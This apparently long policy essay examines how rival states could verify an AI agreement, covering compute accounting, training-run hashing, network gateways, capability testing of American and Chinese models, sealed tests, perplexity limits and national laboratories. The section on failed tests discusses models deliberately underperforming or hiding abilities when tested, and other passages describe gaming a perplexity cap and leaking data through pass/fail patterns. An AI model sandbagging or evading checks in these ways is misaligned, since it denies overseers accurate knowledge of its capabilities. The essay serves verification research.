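| Proof | Analysis of data from the three hardware layers | Re-running declared work; secure computing inside chips | Pilots on small numbers of servers |
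| Infrastructure | Security features in chips, network taps, analogue sensors | Location checks, limits on data links, secure processors beside chips | Early location tools; otherwise mostly designs and pilots |

Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start visiting declared data centres almost immediately. They would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. This would establish how much computing power a site had, but not what the chips were calculating.

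Engineers who work at a site may know about violations there. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points to the US financial regulator's whistleblower programme, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties their reports lead to and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Full-time government inspectors have also worked at every American nuclear power station since 1978. Neither precedent involves a rival state, and an engineer who reports a secret government project risks much more than one who reports a fraudulent employer. Baker and colleagues accept that the value of whistleblowers depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

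Company declarations are the easiest form of oversight. The European Union, the United States and China already require some reporting from AI developers, but the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting cannot replace outside checks.

The simplest way to prove what happened in a training run is to repeat part of it. During the run, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model and sends the verifier hashes of the copy, the training data and the software. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. The verifier later picks a stretch of the run at random. A data centre that both sides trust repeats the training from the saved copy at the start of that stretch and checks that the result matches the next copy.

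Relatively few random checks can cover a great deal of computing. If a developer has falsified 0.1% of its records, the chance that 3,200 random checks find at least one false record is 1 − 0.999<sup>3,200</sup>, or about 96%. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that this chance doesn't depend on the total number of records.

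The same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips. The verifier has to allow for these differences, and a cheating state may be able to hide something within that allowance. The trusted data centre is a bigger problem, since neither government will want to send its most valuable models to a building that the other helped to equip.

Cryptography might remove the need for such a building. Lawfare describes techniques that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove that the result is correct without revealing the data. Zero-knowledge proofs, the idea behind the Princeton warhead experiment, are one example. But *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a complete monitoring system, treats them as a backup until they mature. Some Nvidia chips can already run approved software on data that the chips'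 owner cannot see, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that this protection would withstand an attack by a government.

Engineers have started to test the simpler methods. The hardware firm Amodo is building a pilot that taps the network of a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and repeats their calculations, according to its paper *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Another company, Lucid Computing, has fitted monitoring equipment to H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team attacks the equipment, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. This is the right kind of test, but Amodo gives no results for either project, and a few racks contain far fewer than 10,000 chips.

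**Infrastructure.** Cankaya and colleagues have designed a gateway for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It hashes everything that passes through and sends only the hashes to the verifier. It also rewrites the parts of each message where someone could hide a code, and evens out the timing of the messages. A passive optical splitter gives the host a copy of whatever the verifier receives, so the host can confirm that nothing else is leaking. Neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other, which avoids the dispute over equipment that warhead inspectors faced.

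The gateway is still a design, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. It needs guards and sensors around the site to stop people carrying data out or using a hidden transmitter. Even then, it would make it hard to get a secretly trained model out of the building but would not directly prevent the training run.

A cruder option is to limit the data links between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a slow connection to the outside. The slow connection is enough to answer users' questions but not for ordinary large-scale training. On the assumptions used above, such a group would need about six years to reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations by itself. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any software. The limit would be less effective if developers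 learned to train models over slower links.

In July 2025, *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, judged that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. The pilots since then are progress towards that goal. *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a 1 December 2026 survey by David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, still judged the technical tools unready for use.

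### Accounting for chip-hours

Under compute accounting, the operator shows what most of its chips were doing, and the verifier checks that the unaccounted-for chip time is too little for an undeclared run. Monitors therefore do not have to identify every calculation.

Ten thousand chips provide 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. At 40% of the chips' top speed, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations takes about 6.9 million chip-hours, so the operator would have to account for at least 68% of the total to rule out a hidden run of that size. At 60% of top speed, the run would take only 4.6 million chip-hours, and the operator would have to account for 79%. The calculation therefore has to use the highest speed a cheat could achieve, and Baker and colleagues list estimating that speed as an open research problem.

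The accounts also have to cover the whole country. Suppose ten such data centres each leave a tenth of their time unexplained. None of them has enough unexplained time for a violation, but together they have 21.6 million chip-hours, enough for three undeclared runs if the developer can spread the training across sites. Analogue sensors, such as power meters, can help show whether the declared work adds up to the total. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to tell training from other work by power use alone if the operator tried to disguise it.

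### Uncounted chips and better algorithms

Accounting works only for chips that the verifier knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research group, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work will trace many of the rest, but that about a million will remain unaccounted for. Most of these probably belong to ordinary businesses. But if a state had hidden 1% of them, it would have 10,000 chips, enough for the undeclared 90-day run in the example. With 100,000, it could finish the run in nine days.

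New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the specialised memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. If the parties began tracking every chip at the factory, the hidden stock would stop growing and gradually become obsolete. Koopmanschap and Barten think that in the meantime nobody could rule out a concealed site with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

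Better algorithms weaken the threshold even when the count is perfect. Suppose improved training methods halve the compute needed for a given model every year. After three years, a model that once took 10<sup>25</sup> operations takes 1.25 × 10<sup>24</sup>. A developer could train it in 90 days on 400 chips instead of 3,200, and would not have to declare it. The parties could lower the threshold each year, but would then have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

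Restricting the research that produces these improvements would be harder still. Scher cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models needed fewer than eight H100s to develop. Nobody has a reliable way to find every group of eight chips. But some ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers usually need more chips to confirm the important results, which makes their work easier to detect.

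Models can also become more capable without another training run. Daley notes that some gain new abilities when they use more compute to reason before answering. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that total training compute reveals too little about what a model is or how people use it. That is a strong objection to a treaty that relies on a compute threshold to keep AI safe. It matters less for an agreement meant to give warning, because a very large run is still worth knowing about. The parties would need capability evaluations to find out what the resulting model can do.

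### Where the nuclear comparison helps

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and found that much of the value of comparing AI with nuclear weapons does not depend on close similarity. Critics often argue that the two are too different for one to teach much about the other, but even learning that a successful nuclear policy would probably fail for AI is useful.

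The comparison with arms control is most helpful on method. Arms-control accounting follows each missile from the factory to its destruction, and this approach suits chips well because only a handful of factories make them. Random sampling and agreed procedures for anomalies also carry over. A hash might fail to match because of a software fault or a cosmic ray, and the parties would need a way to find the cause before they accused each other of cheating.

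Baker's 2023 study of nuclear verification concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying large-scale AI development would be no worse than those managed in nuclear arms control. That preparation included affordable ways to check hardware without exposing its owner's data. Engineers are only now testing such tools. Verifying AI development therefore still faces technical as well as political obstacles, whereas the main obstacle to nuclear verification may have been political.

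The comparison is weaker where civilian and military uses overlap. Daley draws on the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who ask how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is embedded in ordinary industry. Missile silos are easy to recognise and are separate from civilian life. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and may be in a factory full of trade secrets. Daley places AI computing between the two. A big data centre is as visible as a missile base, but the same chips can serve a commercial chatbot, a university and an intelligence agency.

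The sample agreement avoids part of this difficulty by covering every large run, whatever its purpose, much as Argentina and Brazil's ban covered every nuclear explosion. But such broad coverage would bring monitors close to commercial and military secrets that a narrower agreement might not involve.

A compute threshold also becomes outdated, because the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. Monitors could therefore measure a training run's compute exactly and still misjudge the model. A limit on explosive power does not have this problem, since an explosion of 150 kilotons did the same damage in 1990 as in 1974.

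The biggest difference between AI models and weapons is that models are easy to copy. A trained model is a file that its owner can copy in minutes and store on equipment that looks like any other, so nobody could prove that the last copy was gone, whereas a second warhead has to be built and inspectors can watch a missile being cut up. Monitors would therefore have to detect an undeclared training run while it was under way, which in the example would give them at most 90 days. Chips are harder to copy, and a state needs many of them to use a powerful model on a large scale, so counting chips would still be of some use after monitors could no longer track copies of the model.

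## How could rival states test what each other's AI systems can do?

Honest testers can easily disagree about what an AI model can do, whereas honest inspectors counting the chips in a building should get the same number. Testers can observe a capability only when the model performs a task they set, and the result depends on elicitation, meaning the effort, tools and attempts used to bring out the model's best performance. The result can also go out of date, because the developer can continue training the model the day after the test.

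The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has measured how quickly this happens in cybersecurity. It estimates the length of the longest task that leading models can complete on their own 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In February 2026 it found that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that pace, the length grows almost sixfold in a year, so an annual test's results would soon describe models much weaker than the newest ones.

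### How many attempts make a test?

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a particular network each time it tries. A tester who lets it try once will probably see it fail. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If the model has an independent 5% chance of breaking in on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 92%. An attacker needs only one success and can usually tell when it has happened, so for practical purposes this model can break in.

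| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 89% | More than 99.9% |

The parties to an agreement would therefore have to specify the task and also how many attempts the model gets, which tools it can use, what access it starts with, and how many tokens (word fragments) it may process. Testers currently choose these limits to suit each test. AISI assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens in its estimate of task length but allowed 100 million in its tests on one simulated network.

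The formula can also mislead, because real attempts are not fully independent. A model that averages 5% over 100 tasks might solve five of them every time and the other 95 never, in which case more attempts would not solve any more. Testers need to report results task by task to reveal such cases.

Rival states also need to agree on which measure to report. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of an OpenAI model, found that the model solved 20 of 22 short hacking challenges "at least once" and had an average success rate of 59% on a set of longer attack scenarios. Both measures are reasonable, but a treaty limit written in terms of one cannot be checked against results reported in the other.

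### Models that a rival can test alone

Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can run and test these models on their own chips without asking the developer, so such tests resemble national technical means more than cooperative monitoring. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the government's standards agency, does this testing. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models.

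In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. It ran the model on rented Nvidia chips with the settings DeepSeek recommended. To check its setup, it first reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results on a set of hard science questions. It then ran nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, which it had committed to before seeing the scores. Two were not public, so DeepSeek is very unlikely to have trained the model on them.

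CAISI combined the scores with a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability *θ* and a task has difficulty *δ*, the chance of success is:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}$$

CAISI estimated the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties from all the results, then converted the abilities to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That gap multiplies the odds by about 12, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving.

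CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models, while DeepSeek's own results put the gap at about two months. The estimates could differ without either side falsifying anything, because the gap depends heavily on the choice of test. On one public mathematics benchmark, DeepSeek V4 scored 96% and GPT-5.5 scored 99%. On a private test of converting software from one programming language to another, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

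An American agency has an interest in finding that American models lead. Choosing the benchmarks in advance is a good safeguard against picking convenient ones afterwards, and others can repeat the public tests. But China cannot check the private ones. Sandia's designers wanted every party to be able to examine the monitoring equipment. Publishing the private test questions would let China examine them too, but it would make the tests much less useful.

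A second evaluation shows how much the result depends on the number of attempts. In July 2026, CAISI (2026) and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, before its weights were public. One test, "The Last Ones", was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models had completed it in six and seven of ten.

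If an agreement banned any model that could complete the attack at least once in ten attempts, all three would break the rule, but if it banned only models that succeeded in at least half their attempts, only the American models would. The result also depends on chance, because a model with a true success rate of 10% has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row. If the same test had been repeated, Kimi K3 might well have appeared unable to complete the attack at all.

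The two institutes also tested Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. It scored about 32%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target, while the American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. The American models were tested with their safeguards switched off, because otherwise the test would partly have measured how often they refused to help with hacking.

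When each country tests the other's models without the other's cooperation, the United States gets much better information than China, at least while Chinese developers keep publishing their weights and American ones mostly do not. The United States can download a Chinese model, remove its safeguards and study it for months. A Chinese institute that wants to test a leading American model mostly has to use the company's public service, where the safeguards stay on and the company can see every question. OpenAI does have a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests, but only for approved users.

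The results also go out of date quickly. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi did about as well on three new simulated networks as an Anthropic model from June. A published model may not be its developer's best, and testers need the owner's consent to test anything a company or government hasn't released.

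### Models that only their owner can run

There are four main ways to test an internal model, and each requires the two sides to trust something different:

| Method | What the testing state must trust | What the host must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Each side sends the other its results | That the host tried hard and reported everything | That the rival will not exploit what it learns |
| Both sides run the same test at home | That the host used the right model and did not prepare it for the questions | That the rival was equally honest with its own models |
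| An outside evaluator runs the test | The evaluator's competence and independence | The evaluator's discretion and its protection against theft |
| A sealed machine runs the test | The machine, and that the right model is inside | That the machine releases nothing but the agreed answer |

Exchanging results is easy and could start at once, but those reporting the results may have reasons to skew them. DeepSeek had a commercial reason to publish flattering scores. A state that had promised to keep its models below some level of capability would have a reason to report low scores. It could get them without falsifying anything by allowing the model only a few attempts, a tight token limit and poor tools.

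A shared test settles which benchmark to use, but the host still controls how much effort goes into the test and receives the questions. A company that wanted a high score could train its model on the answers, and a state that wanted a low score could train its model to get them wrong. The parties could draw fresh questions at random from a large pool for each test, but the host would still see them once the test began.

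An outside evaluator can keep the test questions from the host and decide how much effort to put into finding out what the system can do. But the host has to give the evaluator access to one of its most valuable secrets, and the two rivals have to agree on an evaluator they both trust. The closest examples so far come from countries that are friendly with each other.

### A British test of American models

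AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes how a state tested another country's models with their developer's consent. AISI had been building harder networks since April, when an Anthropic model became the first to complete "The Last Ones". The designers of that network had left a weak route for models to find, but the new network, Zero Energy, had no such route. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), AISI built Zero Energy over five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

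Zero Energy imitates the computer network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI set three OpenAI models to break into it without human help:

- **GPT-6.2 Astra** succeeded in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.
- **GPT-6 Astra** succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429. An unrelated fault in the computing equipment ended the twelfth.
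- **GPT-5.6 Sol**, from July, failed every time.

Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence of a high success rate, because a true rate below about 78% would give less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. AISI also reported that the two Astra models had formed hypotheses, run experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen before in tests of this kind.

How far the result applies outside the test depends on the conditions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists most of them:

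| Condition | Probable effect on the models' results |
|---|---|
| Cyber safeguards switched off | Better than in public use |
| A setup error gave the models extra access to internal systems | Better than for an attacker starting outside the network |
| Automatic defences but no security staff on watch | Better than against an alert company |
| No internet access | Worse than for an attacker who could look things up |
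| A small network with no cloud systems or real users | Unclear, since there were fewer ways in but less to search |
| Limited time, tokens and prompting | Worse than the models' best |

The setup error is the most instructive of these for rivals. The models had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether they could have got in from outside, and AISI plans to test the two starting points separately. AISI found the error in its own network and disclosed it. If a Chinese institute had made the same mistake while testing an American model under a treaty, the two governments might have argued for months over whether it was a mistake. They would need an agreed procedure for such anomalies, as they would for a broken seal or a false radiation alarm.

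Zero Energy also shows how quickly a test can stop distinguishing between models. AISI had expected it to be much longer before any model solved the network, but two did so the first time anyone used it. Both now score 100%, and only their time and cost show that the newer one is better. Negotiators who took a year to agree on such a test might find that every leading model already passed it.

### A sealed test

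AISI could watch what the models did and work out why a run had failed. That openness is a problem between rivals, because the host does not want to reveal its model and the tester does not want to reveal its questions. The questions might show what the tester's experts know about a software flaw or a dangerous virus. Warhead inspection was simpler in this respect, because only the host had a secret to protect.

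A sealed test would work roughly as follows. The host loads the model into an isolated computer and gives the tester a hash of the weights, so neither side can later dispute which version was tested. The tester loads encrypted questions and a program that marks the answers. The computer runs the agreed number of attempts, displays a score and erases everything else. No government appears to have tested a rival's secret model this way.

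A total score out of 50 reveals little, because it carries less than six bits of information. Reporting which questions the model passed would be less safe, because a dishonest tester could ask the model about its own training and write a marking program that encodes the answers in the pattern of passes and failures. The host should therefore insist on a total score and limit how often the test can run.

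The equipment would raise the same dispute as an information barrier for warheads, because whoever builds the computer could hide something in it. The tester must also find out whether the host has loaded its best model or a weaker one. A hash identifies the loaded file but does not show what other models the host has. If the two sides were also monitoring training runs, the tester could require the hash to match the last saved copy from a declared run, but the host might have trained that copy further after saving it.

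Equipment faults are also harder to spot in a sealed test. In the Zero Energy tests, AISI could see that the equipment had failed in GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. A sealed computer that showed only a total might have counted the run as a failed attempt. A sealed test of hacking would have to contain the entire simulated network and run for many hours without anyone checking that it still worked. Short questions with clear answers are much better suited to sealed tests, but they reveal less about what a model can do when it works alone for a day.

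### What a failed test proves

A success proves that the model can do the task under the test's conditions, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. If a model fails ten independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. AISI acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompts, and it described the two Astra models' results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

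More attempts reduce this kind of doubt, but they do not help if the model is deliberately underperforming. Its developer might have trained it to fail certain tasks, or the model might detect that it is being tested and hold back. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival's model has a dangerous capability, and that 50 attempts would reveal the capability, if present, 92% of the time. If the model fails all 50, the probability that it has the capability drops to about 7%. If there is also a 30% chance that a capable model would hide its ability, the same 50 failures lower the probability only to about 26%, and no number of attempts could bring it below 23%.

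This resembles the dispute over Soviet test yields, where averaging more explosions did not correct a wrong assumption about the rock, and correcting it took a different kind of data. For AI, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests giving the model extra training designed to bring out abilities that its developer has hidden. A tester who has the weights can do this, but one who sees only a score from a sealed machine needs the host to allow the training inside that machine.

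### Could a common limit use one number?

Hacking tests go out of date and depend on effort, so a steadier measure would be attractive. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity. This measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training. The model reads a passage it has not seen before and gives a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability *p<sub>i</sub>* to the token that really came next, then over *n* tokens:

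$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i \qquad\qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

The first quantity, *L*, is the loss, and lower is better. OpenAI measured it on some of its own code, which it kept out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, from 2022, and about 0.76 when models began to solve open problems in mathematics. The typical probability a model gave to the right token therefore rose from 37% to 47%.

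Pachocki wants AI companies to adopt "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specified milestone. Perplexity is useful for this because it can be measured without clever prompts or repeated attempts, and it changes smoothly instead of jumping from fail to pass. It also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a limit on compute misses.

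It would have given some warning this year, too. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. But OpenAI acknowledged that its sample of unseen code was small. A change in how its models split text into tokens might also have distorted the trend, a possibility discussed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026). Longer tokens are harder to predict, so they raise the loss even if the model is no worse.

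Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published the company's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results. Developers can shift the figure by changing how they train the model or format the test. And a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

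Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models, as listed by oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news page, support the first objection. They compare loss with an index of overall capability that Anthropic uses internally:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

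o3 and GPT-4o have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. Lorica (2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but is less capable than o3, so a loss limit set between 0.88 and 0.90 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

Even so, a cap might slow progress considerably. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that open-weight models with the same perplexity improved about 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the estimate would apply so directly to them, since companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

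Larsen and colleagues favour a cap but show how easily a developer could defeat it. A model that gives zero probability to the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, though it may be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick immediately but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the cap held, then use them all at once if it ended or someone broke it.

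Pachocki and Kaplan were writing about companies that measure their own models. Each company tests on its own private code, so OpenAI's 0.90 and Anthropic's 0.90 mean different things, and only the trends can be compared. The United States and China would first need a common text, which Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble fairly easily. Measuring loss per character instead of per token would remove much of the distortion that arises because models divide text into tokens differently. The text would have to stay secret until the test, because a state under a cap would want its model to do badly and could train it to fail on passages known in advance.

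Perplexity suits a sealed test because the model only has to read the text once, with no tools or simulated network, and the machine only has to release one number. But the host would hand over a pretrained model, and the dangerous abilities might come from what the host did to that model afterwards. So the parties would also need to test the finished model on tasks they cared about, with a fixed amount of effort.

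Kaplan also prefers to use several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last may be the most important for warning a state that its rival is about to pull ahead. It is also the hardest to check from outside, because the evidence is in how a company's researchers spend their time, which no sealed machine can measure.

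## Are national laboratories suited to verifying AI?

For a sealed test, someone would have to build the machine, write the questions, and look for ways to defeat the test before the other side found them. American weapons laboratories did much the same work for missile treaties, and they now also have a few years' experience with AI. So far they have mostly tested American companies' models and built systems for their own government.

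### Testing commercial models

In April 2024, NNSA specialists started checking whether Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, would reveal information that could help someone make a nuclear weapon, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). They worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed no leading model had been placed in before. The setting matters because some correct answers are classified, and a tester who doesn't know them cannot tell a dangerous answer from one that is confident but wrong.

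The NNSA and the laboratories then helped Anthropic build a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear matters from harmless ones. It was right 96% of the time in preliminary tests, and Anthropic now runs it on real conversations. If it errs equally often on both kinds of conversation, and one nuclear conversation in 1,000 is worrying, about 98% of its alarms will be false. This work is useful for screening a company's customers but is little help in working out how to check a rival state.

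CAISI leads a wider group of agencies called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). The Department of Energy joined at the start with ten of its laboratories, including Sandia and Livermore. By May 2026 the group had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. According to the Department of Energy's *AI*, the NNSA leads the government's testing for nuclear and radiological risk. The department also helps coordinate assessments of chemical and biological threats.

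The laboratories' equipment has not kept up with this work. The Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for replacing old computer systems, is giving the NNSA $28.4 million, partly because poor infrastructure prevents the agency from evaluating AI models quickly. That money also has to pay for emergency-response systems, including one that monitors wildfires, according to the fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure*. Livermore has a newer site, Mjölnir, but researchers there evaluate AI models that help to plan and run the electricity grid, according to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026).

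### Building AI for the state

The laboratories' larger AI programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 to speed up research with AI. In the order, the White House describes "a race for global technology dominance" and compares the effort with the Manhattan Project. FedScoop reports that the programme is to combine the laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with AI agents and models trained for particular sciences.

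Horwath's *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that the two laboratories were chosen in July 2026 to lead 13 projects in the $5 billion Genesis Mission. The subjects, which include fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals, look mostly civilian, but the weapons side of the Department of Energy is also involved. ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA introduces AI flight test vehicle* (2026) reports that a month earlier the NNSA unveiled Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle it had designed with the help of AI. The NNSA has also sought partners in industry and universities to develop "self-improving AI models for advanced physics and engineering".

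### Who has the job in law?

In October 2024, President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 directed the NNSA to develop rapid, systematic tests of whether AI models add to nuclear and radiological dangers. President Trump rescinded it on 5 June 2026 and replaced it with a memorandum that *Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes as putting speed of adoption ahead of governance.

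Under the new memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the energy secretary shares with other officials tasks such as planning secure computing facilities and an AI test range, and setting up partnerships with companies, which may involve joint attempts to break AI systems. The secretary must also apply Genesis to national security. But the memorandum gives the task of proposing standard test methods to the director of national intelligence and the NSA, the agency responsible for electronic intelligence. The public text gives the NNSA no specific duty to test commercial models for nuclear risk, although a classified annex may assign one. Rescinding the old instruction did not forbid such testing.

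Three days earlier Trump had signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which deals with AI models that are good at hacking. It makes the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency responsible for a classified benchmark. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", and their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order does not name the Energy Department or its laboratories, so they could take part only under the phrase "other agencies, as appropriate".

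That might still leave the laboratories plenty to do. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not settle which organisations should do some of the technical work, or how much money they will have for it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides who meets it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes adding independent assessors from federally funded research centres, but none of its four examples, which include MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, is an Energy Department laboratory, and all four already work with the Defense Department.

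Neither document directs anyone to prepare to verify an AI agreement with another state. In the June memorandum, verification means checking that America's own systems work. The laboratories can do some preparatory research within their existing programmes, but a sustained role in verifying AI would probably need funding and a new instruction from the president or Congress.

### Proposals to involve the laboratories

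The most direct proposal comes from Sandia itself. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Camp and Bachman (2025) suggest the national laboratories as "a venue and conduit" for talks between Americans and Chinese on AI. They count at least eight unofficial or semi-official meetings since 2022, in which most participants had a background in foreign policy or the military. They think more engineers, scientists and people from industry would help to identify technical problems.

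This diagnosis is sensible, since a diplomat can agree that the parties will "monitor large training runs" without noticing that "run" has no settled meaning. But the paper also recommends its authors' own institution, Sandia's Cooperative Monitoring Center, as a "neutral third party". Sandia works for the NNSA, and elsewhere in the paper Camp and Bachman want the Center to study whether an international AI body would be in the United States' national interest. That is a proper job for an American laboratory, but a neutral party would not do it for one side. The Center could still be a fair host, as it apparently was for Indians and Pakistanis, whose dispute was not with the United States.

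A second proposal is to start work on the technology before seeking an agreement. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers a scenario in which the US government has taken over the development of AI that can match people at every kind of mental work. If the project concluded that continuing was too dangerous, it would want an agreement with China to slow down. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore suggests setting up a verification team in advance at an Energy Department laboratory, possibly Sandia, which already works on remote sensing and verification.

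The team would adapt old methods, such as monitoring electricity use, and develop new controls inside chips. One option is a chip that stops working without a current licence. Another is a programmable device that blocks forbidden calculations, and its proponents think they could build a convincing prototype in about 18 months. Nvidia would do some of the chip work under a defence contract, and the government could compel the company to prioritise that contract.

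Hastings-Woodhouse would keep the verifiers outside the core AI project, with less strict security clearances, so that they could work with foreign colleagues. She argues that verification tools are far less sensitive than the models. This is right for a seal or a power meter, which both sides must be able to examine anyway. It is less convincing for research into how monitoring devices can be defeated, because a team that knows how to defeat a device also knows how to cheat. Foreign partners would have to share the design of the equipment, but not necessarily every attack on it.

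In September 2026 Panda and James McKeon, who both come from the nuclear field, proposed an "expert verification exchange". They argue that people working on AI verification and nuclear verification need to talk to each other much more. AI researchers often borrow from IAEA safeguards and arms-control treaties without distinguishing between them, and even excellent technical work may fail when someone has to turn it into an agreement and a lasting institution. The exchange would cost little and would not need a laboratory to run it. It could also include retired inspectors and negotiators, whose experience will soon be lost.

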